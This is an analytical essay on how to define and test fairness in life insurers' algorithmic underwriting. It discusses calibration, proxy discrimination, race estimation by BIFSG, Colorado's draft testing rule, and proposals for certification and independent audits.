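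PartnerRe's *What's Fair in Fairness Metrics* (2026) also argues that prices should follow risk. PartnerRe is a reinsurer, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its simulation is useful. It compared two invented datasets, one in which a risk score predicted the outcome within each group and one in which the score tracked only group membership. Measures of selection rates and error rates gave nearly identical results for both, so they could not distinguish a real difference in risk from proxy discrimination.

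PartnerRe left calibration out of that comparison because it had turned the scores into accept-or-decline decisions. In the earlier example, calibration distinguishes the two cases. In case one, where the flag only tracks the group, flagged applicants all pay 2.75, but those from A die at a rate of 2 and those from B at a rate of 3. This is a good reason to make calibration within groups a minimum requirement, although checking it requires data on race and many deaths.

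Panelists at an April 2024 summit held by Filabi's center took a similar view. Filabi moderated the session, "Unpacking Fairness", with Lisa Schilling of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute and Peggy Tsai, chief data officer of BigID. According to The American College of Financial Services' *Insights and Highlights* (2024), the panelists discussed accurate risk classes, aligned with expected claims, as a possible foundation of actuarial fairness. They also wanted insurers to check data before building models and to keep recalibrating the models afterward. The College does not present these views as Filabi's own.

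Krafcheck, Balnozan and Huang (2026) endorse no single metric in *Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance*, and find that individual and group fairness are usually impossible to achieve together. In The Actuary's *Ensuring Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Huang similarly describes the work with Xin as a "menu" of options for different regulatory regimes.

One of those definitions is *conditional demographic parity*, which allows price gaps that come from legitimate risk factors but restricts those that come from illegitimate proxies. Case two meets this definition if the flag is a legitimate factor. Statistics can show that the flag predicts deaths, but that doesn't settle whether it is legitimate, a question Filabi and Duffy raise about prison records.

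### Accurate data, biased results

Filabi and Duffy warn that audits can miss the injustice reflected in prison records that are accurate but biased. Auditors who compare a model's errors for Black and white households could find equal error rates, but the comparison would not account for the high rate at which the United States imprisons Black people.

This argument combines two problems. One is that a correct record can be a poor measure of conduct. Schilling (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities with Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance Processes*, gives a parallel from car insurance. Two drivers from different parts of a city have similar histories of accidents and speeding tickets. The insurer declines the first, who has two drunk-driving charges, and covers the second, who has none. But police may enforce the law more strictly in the first driver's area, or prosecutors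 in the second driver's area may more often accept a plea to a lesser charge. In either case, both records would be correct but not comparable. If the same record signals less danger in one group than in another, calibration within groups will fail, and the insurer can correct for it.

The other problem remains even if a prison record predicts death equally well for everyone, perhaps because prison itself damages health. The price then matches the risk, so Filabi and Duffy's objection has to be moral. A court punishes someone too harshly because of race, the punishment shortens that person's life, and the insurer then charges more for the shorter life. The insurer cannot answer this objection by comparing prices with claims, because the higher claims are real.

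It is hard to decide which factors to exclude as unfair. Schilling points out that income predicts mortality and depends partly on the income of one's parents, and that people in a segregated city may not freely choose where they live. The Casualty Actuarial Society gives the example of diabetes, which directly predicts health costs but is more common in some racial and ethnic groups. If insurers had to drop every factor with an unjust or unchosen cause, they would lose much of their medical evidence too. A rule against factors outside people's control would be too broad, because it would exclude age.

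The same objection applies to practices that long predate AI. Life insurers typically charge less per dollar of coverage on larger policies, partly because the people who buy them die less often. In one of Schilling's illustrations, one customer pays $100 for a given amount of coverage, while another who buys twice as much pays $64 for that same amount. About $21 of the $36 difference comes from lower mortality, and the rest comes from spreading fixed costs over a larger policy. Schilling asks whether such pricing is fair if policy size is a proxy for income. If Black policyholders have smaller policies, as Filabi and Duffy report, they will tend to pay more per dollar of coverage.

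### The cost of ignoring a real risk

Actuaries reply that insurers still have to pay the claims. If an insurer ignores prison records that do predict death, other customers cover the difference, and some may leave, as healthier customers do when everyone is charged the same price. Actuaries call this *adverse selection*. Schilling adds that the people who leave may be those who most need cover. If insurers ignored age, for example, many young families would find the price too high and go without protection against an earner's death.

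The strength of this reply depends on how much riskier flagged applicants are. Under the flat price of 2.2 in case two, unflagged applicants pay 10% more than they cost. If a quarter of them leave, the price has to rise only to 2.25, and if half leave, to 2.33. But if flagged applicants died at a rate of 20 per 1,000, the flat price would start at 5.6, nearly three times what unflagged applicants cost, and few of them would stay. The white paper gives no figure for how strongly incarceration predicts death among insurance applicants, so it is hard to say which example is more realistic.

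The choice also depends on whether competitors must follow the same rule. A rule for the whole market stops rivals from luring away the customers who are cheapest to insure, although healthy customers can still go without insurance. The European Union has required sex-neutral insurance prices since late 2012, as Schilling notes, even though women live longer. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the example of private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone on a plan pays the same premium regardless of health. That system depends on a risk equalization scheme, which moves money toward insurers with costlier customers. An ineffective scheme could, according to the paper, undermine fairness across the market.

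Huang and Xin tested several fairness methods on French car insurance data, with gender as the protected trait. Accuracy fell modestly, and in some scenarios the fairer models attracted more low-risk drivers and fewer high-risk ones. Findings about gender in car insurance are weak evidence about prison records in life insurance, but they suggest that insurers should estimate the cost of dropping a factor before they call it unaffordable.

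### Accuracy, significance and outcomes

Filabi and Duffy propose three standards for algorithms: the accuracy of the data, its actuarial significance, and target outcomes. At the 2022 hearing, Filabi presented them as questions regulators could ask the industry, according to NCOIL's *Draft Minutes* (2022).

A reviewer checking *accuracy* would ask not only whether the entries are correct, but also whether the data reflect what the person actually did and whether systemic or institutional bias affects the data. In Filabi's example, a customer's card records may correctly show many purchases of cigarettes or alcohol, but they do not show who smoked or drank.

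*Actuarial significance* is how much an input contributes to evaluating the risk. Filabi suggested a sliding scale that gives more weight to data about smoking itself, whose link to mortality is well established, and less to data that only suggest smoking. For example, suppose smoking doubles the death rate from 2 to 4 per 1,000. If 80% of people who regularly buy cigarettes smoke, the death rate for that group is 3.6. If only 30% of people who buy lighters smoke, the rate for that group is 2.6. As the data get further from the behavior, they predict mortality less well, and more of the people charged for the risk of smoking are nonsmokers.

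The American College of Financial Services states a firmer rule in its summary of the research, that an input is permissible only if it has a causal link to the risk or meets an agreed threshold of significance and accuracy. This would be stricter than current professional guidance, since the actuarial standard that Schilling cites requires a relevant correlation but no proof of cause. Neither the white paper nor Filabi's testimony proposes a number for the threshold, although their main criticism of existing law is that it lacks one.

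The causal half of the rule is also hard to apply. PartnerRe notes that life insurers can rarely establish a simple, direct causal link. Body mass index affects mortality through other conditions, but an insurer can trace and explain the path. Location may correlate with mortality through so many influences that an insurer cannot attribute the link to any one. Depending on how strictly "causal" is read, both factors or neither might qualify for automatic approval.

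A deeper problem is that the rule could permit insurers to use a prison record, which is Filabi and Duffy's example of how accurate data can be unfair. If prison itself shortens lives, the record has a causal link to the risk and automatically passes the significance standard. A regulator could still object to it under the accuracy standard, citing institutional bias, or under the standard for outcomes.

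*Target outcomes* are the results a model should produce, such as the rates at which different demographic groups receive offers and acceptances. The College's summary lists three possible benchmarks: the firm's target clientele, insurance rates before the use of AI, and a more inclusive view, reached by consensus, of who should get coverage and payouts. Filabi asked legislators whether current offer and acceptance rates were a good enough starting point, and whether the industry was doing as well as in the 1980s.

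Whether a model counts as fair can depend on the benchmark. Suppose an insurer used to accept 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and its new model accepts 90% and 70%. The model is an improvement on the past, since both groups gain and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, but it fails demographic parity because the rates still differ. A benchmark based on target clientele is the weakest of the three, because an insurer that has sold mainly to well-off families could treat its exclusion of everyone else as normal. Filabi and Duffy warn that marketing aimed at the most valuable customers may exclude lower-income communities.

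In a talk at the 2024 summit, Filabi and Duffy renamed the standards behavioral validity, actuarial significance and social welfare outcomes. The American College of Financial Services describes the talk in another *Insights and Highlights* article (2024). "Behavioral validity" is clearer than "accuracy", since the cigarette example concerns what a purchase reveals about behavior. "Social welfare outcomes" makes the aim more explicit but still doesn't specify which outcomes would be good enough.

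### Negotiating the outcome

Filabi told the legislators that only the industry and regulators working together could settle the question of outcomes. The standard therefore leaves them to negotiate which meaning of fairness a model should meet.

The fairness criteria conflict, so no one can calculate which is right, and each choice moves costs from some customers to others. Ideas of fairness also change, and a whole life policy may last for decades. Filabi worried that rules that were too quantitative and strict would keep the technology's benefits from consumers, and called the research the beginning of a conversation. Regulators have not settled the question either. Huang said in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* that the draft testing rules in Colorado and New York did not define fairness.

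But until the parties agree on a definition, each insurer can choose one that its model already meets. Applicants whom insurers decline have the most at stake, but they may be left out of the negotiation because they don't belong to a trade group. The white paper calls for consumer and community groups to take part, but in this part of the testimony Filabi mentioned only the industry and regulators. A negotiated target can also miss some harms. The Actuaries Institute points out that equal prices can hide unequal markups, because an insurer can charge a lower-risk group more than it costs to insure if its members are less likely to shop around.

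A narrower negotiation would reduce these problems. Regulators could require calibration within groups from the start, which would rule out case one and the hidden markup. The parties would then negotiate only over which real risks insurers should ignore and how much other customers should pay as a result. They could agree on prices between full risk pricing and a flat price. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) cites recent research on setting such prices while limiting how much one group of customers subsidizes another.

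## How should insurers' models be tested, and by whom?

Filabi and Duffy propose two checks that insurers' models meet the standards the parties agree on. Before an algorithm goes into use, its developers would certify that they had built it to those standards. An independent body would later audit its outputs.

### Certification and audit

*State Insurance Legislators at the Forefront of Regulating AI* (Duffy and Filabi, 2022) puts the standards first, because both checks measure the algorithm against them. The three standards described earlier would come from actuarial best practice. Filabi told the 2022 hearing that they should apply to the whole industry, since it was hard to imagine only a handful of insurers raising their standards.

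It is less clear who would write and enforce the standards. Filabi wanted the industry and regulators to work together. In a later account of the proposal, The American College of Financial Services calls for national standards but leaves open who should define them. Filabi framed the standards as questions for regulators to ask, which suggests that state regulators would oversee the system. Neither speaker told the legislators what would happen to an insurer that failed an audit.

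According to NCOIL's minutes, outside vendors or insurers' staff who develop models could certify their own work. They would have to follow the standards and have procedures for selecting, controlling and testing models. Self-certification is weak evidence that a model is fair, especially since the deaths that would reveal its errors have not yet happened. But it would identify who vouched for the design, which would make it harder for data sellers, developers and insurers to each disclaim responsibility.

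The audit would check afterward whether the algorithm had worked as intended. Filabi said an auditor could do this even for a proprietary algorithm by examining its outputs. Without seeing any code, an auditor could compare prices and approval rates for different groups, or submit two invented applications that differ in one respect.

An auditor cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether a flag is a proxy. In the earlier examples, an auditor who submitted one application with the flag and one without would find a higher price for the flag both in case one, where it only tracks group membership, and in case two, where it raises the risk of death. To distinguish the cases, the auditor would also need to know who died and which group they belonged to. Checking that a model "worked as intended" is also too weak a test, because the developer in case one intended to predict deaths and succeeded.

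### Who could do the audits?

Filabi and Duffy want an outside auditor partly because insurers and developers have a stake in the result. An outside firm could also bring skills that an insurer lacks and compare data from many companies.

Pooling data is very important in life insurance. In case one, flagged applicants from groups A and B die at rates of 2 and 3 per 1,000 a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need to observe about 39,000 flagged people from each group for a year. Since only a tenth of group A has the flag, that means about 390,000 members of A, which is more customers than many insurers would have.

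An outside body could also hold data on race that insurers don't want or aren't allowed to collect. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) discusses a similar idea from British government work, in which a trusted intermediary would link demographic records to companies' data and run the tests without showing the companies anyone's race. Filabi and Duffy did not suggest this at the hearing.

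Utah representative Jim Dunnigan asked at the hearing who the auditors would be. Duffy said they should be something between a regulatory agency and a body that served only the industry, perhaps an organization with access to data from many insurers, but did not name one. Such a body would need funding, and it would lose much of its independence if insurers paid for it and could choose a different auditor.

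Filabi has continued to support these kinds of checks. The American College of Financial Services' *Azish Filabi Shares Insights* (2025) describes Filabi's comments in a trade magazine as stressing the need for oversight "such as audits, testing, and certification". The wording is the College's, and the comments were about financial advisors' use of AI tools, so they add nothing to the plan for underwriting.

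### Estimating race from names and addresses

Without race data, an auditor has to estimate race. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. A newer version, BIFSG, adds first names. Both versions assume that names and places are unrelated within each racial group, an assumption that fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

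Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter to the most likely group. This method correctly labeled about 65% of Black voters and labeled 32% as white, while it labeled about 7% of white voters as Black.

The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The mislabeling alone would shrink that gap to $1.71, because white people in the "Black" category bring its average down. But the gap by estimated race was $3.42, probably because BIFSG tends to classify people as the racial majority where they live, and premiums also depend on location.

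Errors of this size could change the result of a test with a 5% limit. A true gap of 7% would appear as 4.5% and pass if it shrank in the same proportion as the first figure, and a true gap of 4% would appear as 5.2% and fail if it grew in the same proportion as the second. The study probably overstates the second error for life insurance, because the study's premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. Still, an auditor can't assume that the errors always favor the insurer or always count against it.

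### Colorado's draft test

Colorado tried to turn its 2021 law into a test of this kind. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), the state's insurance division adopted a governance rule for life insurers on September 21, 2023, and released a draft testing rule six days later. The draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have required insurers that use external consumer data to take these steps:

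1. Estimate with BIFSG whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. Compare each minority group's approval rate with that of white applicants. The comparison could adjust for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would lead to step 4.
3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of coverage in the same way. A significant difference of at least 5% would also lead to step 4.
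4. Run two regressions of the approvals or premiums on all the underwriting variables, one with estimated race and one without. If the coefficient on any external variable differed between the two, both that variable and the model using it would count as unfairly discriminatory.
5. Fix the problem immediately, show that the remedy worked, and report the results to the state each year.

The 5% thresholds therefore determined which insurers had to examine their individual variables, not what counted as unfair discrimination. Insurers would have done the testing themselves, without the outside auditor that Filabi and Duffy recommend.

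The division has not adopted the draft, as far as its bulletins and later summaries show. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), reissued on October 22, 2025, confirmed that the division had no testing rule and excused life insurers from describing such tests in their reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The division expected later reports to describe the tests. It reissued the bulletin again on June 10, 2026, and ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the exemption now lasts until the division adopts a testing rule. Unless it has adopted one since June, the reports due on December 1, 2026 did not need to describe any testing.

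The governance rule does apply, and the division extended it to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Insurers must have documented principles for how they design, use and monitor external data and models. They must also have controls for determining whether these discriminate unfairly by race, and must correct any such discrimination that testing finds, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Colorado has not told insurers how to measure this discrimination.

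### What a 5% limit would catch

A 5% limit on the gap between average premiums, used alone, gives the wrong result in both invented cases. In case one, where the flag is a pure proxy, group B pays about 2.5% more than group A, so the model passes. In case two, where the flag accurately measures risk, B pays about 9.5% more, so the model fails. A stronger proxy in case one, made up of ten independent flags, would produce a gap of about 19% and fail the test.

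Read literally, Colorado's draft compares a group's premium with the average for all policies. Group B's premium in case two is 4.5% above that average, so the accurate factor would narrowly pass.

A second stage should separate the two cases. Comparing regressions with and without race is a sensible way to do this, as long as the regressions predict deaths. In case one, the flag's apparent effect of 0.31 deaths per 1,000 disappears once the regression includes group membership, while in case two the effect stays at 1 per 1,000.

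Colorado's draft used approvals and premiums as the outcomes instead. In both cases the flag completely determines the price, so adding group membership changes nothing.

| Test | Case one: pure proxy | Case two: accurate factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average premiums, limit of 5% | 2.5%: passes | 9.5%: fails |
| Flag's effect on price, before and after adding group | 0.31 and 0.31: passes | 1 and 1: passes |
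| Flag's effect on deaths, before and after adding group | 0.31 and 0: fails | 1 and 1: passes |

Real pricing models are more complicated than a simple regression, so adding race would shift some coefficients, but often for reasons unrelated to whether a variable predicts deaths. The draft also omits any comparison of premiums with claims, although the test in Colorado's statute is whether a disparity exceeds what losses and costs can reasonably explain.

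The better version has a precedent. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the Federal Trade Commission used a similar comparison in 2007 to study whether credit scores stood in for race in models of car insurance claims.

### The industry's objections

Insurers objected that the draft left them too little flexibility in setting up the regressions, according to Xin and colleagues. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade group, presented its own version, which gave insurers more choice over outcomes, control variables and methods of estimating race. It also adjusted for the model's output, so the test would detect racial differences that the output did not already explain.

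Some of the criticism of the draft is right. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's aim but told the division that adding any variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. Nearly every external variable could therefore fail a rule that sets no minimum size for the change. The Academy also asked why the first stage did not control for health history. Without that control, an insurer could exceed 5% because of ordinary medical evidence that the Colorado statute lets it use. The Academy warned that using different census data or ways of assigning people to groups could change the conclusions.

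These problems are a reason to improve the test rather than let each insurer design its own. The division could set a minimum size for the change in a coefficient, add health history to the controls, and specify one method of estimating race. The trade group's adjustment for model output would create a worse problem if the outcome were price. In case one, everyone with the same score pays the same price, so the test would find no racial difference even though the score is the proxy. If the outcome were deaths, the same adjustment would be useful because it would check calibration within groups.

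Small insurers have a stronger complaint, since they may have too few applicants for reliable results. Under Colorado's draft, though, having few applicants would have helped them. An insurer with an estimated gap of 8%, give or take 10 points, would have found no statistically significant difference and so would not have had to test further.

Huang and Hooker propose *equivalence testing*, which requires evidence that a gap is small. With a 5% limit, an insurer passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5% and 5%. An estimate of 2.5%, give or take 1 point, would pass. The small insurer's result would count as "insufficient information", and the insurer would have to collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance. This puts the burden of proof on the company that controls the model. It also helps large insurers, because a tiny gap no longer counts against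 them merely for being statistically significant.

### A formula that can hide a proxy

Huang and Hooker also found an error in the usual way of testing whether a coefficient changes when race enters a regression. The two coefficients come from the same price quotes, so they tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The correct variance of the difference between them is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂)

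where b₁ is the coefficient without race and b₂ the coefficient with it. The usual test treats the two as independent and omits the last term. When that term is large and positive, the test greatly overstates the uncertainty and can miss a real change.

Huang and Hooker tried both formulas on ProPublica's Illinois car insurance data, part of the investigation that Angwin described to NCOIL in 2021. The data contain quotes from 34 insurers in 923 ZIP codes. The suspected proxy was the average insurance loss per vehicle in each ZIP code. They checked how much its coefficient changed when they added an indicator for areas where at least half the residents were not white.

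At one insurer, Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient changed by 12.5%. The usual formula gave a test statistic of 1.34, below the cutoff of 1.645, while the corrected formula gave 15.73. The correction raised the number of insurers with a significant change from none to all 34. At sixteen of them, the change also exceeded 10%, a threshold the researchers had set to exclude trivial changes, and the researchers flagged those insurers as proxy discriminators.

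The statistical correction matters more than the label. Average losses measure risk, and Huang and Hooker treat them as a legitimate rating factor elsewhere in the same paper. Their regressions also use prices rather than claims as the outcome, so they share the weakness of Colorado's second stage. The researchers present the data as an illustration because it covers neighborhoods and one type of driver.

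A separate test in the paper compared prices after adjusting for average losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. Drivers in mostly minority areas paid $34 to $158 more a year, and every insurer exceeded the 5% limit. Both the standard and corrected formulas detected those gaps.

This particular error would not have let insurers pass under Colorado's draft, because the draft's second stage had no significance test. If the division adds one in response to the actuaries' criticism, it will need the corrected formula.

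### New York and the NAIC

Other regulators have adopted parts of Filabi and Duffy's recommendations. New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, encourages insurers to assess whether their underwriting or pricing has disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes. According to Xin and colleagues, the letter lets insurers choose how to do the assessment and does not require them to collect more data on race, which they may infer by accepted statistical methods. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin, which state regulators can adopt, emphasizes that insurers should test their AI systems for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination.

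Both documents therefore address outcome testing, and Colorado's governance rule overlaps with certification because it covers how insurers design and monitor models. These approaches rely mainly on insurers to test their own models and include no close equivalent of the independent audit. They also do not create the body Duffy described, which would have data from many companies.

The NAIC has also been piloting a tool in 2026 for regulators to evaluate insurers' AI systems. Such a review is independent of the insurer, but Duffy wanted someone other than a government agency to do it. Filabi and Duffy have not settled on one kind of test. In their 2024 talk, they contrasted a fixed 5% threshold with letting insurers develop their own methods, and left open who should have the authority to choose.
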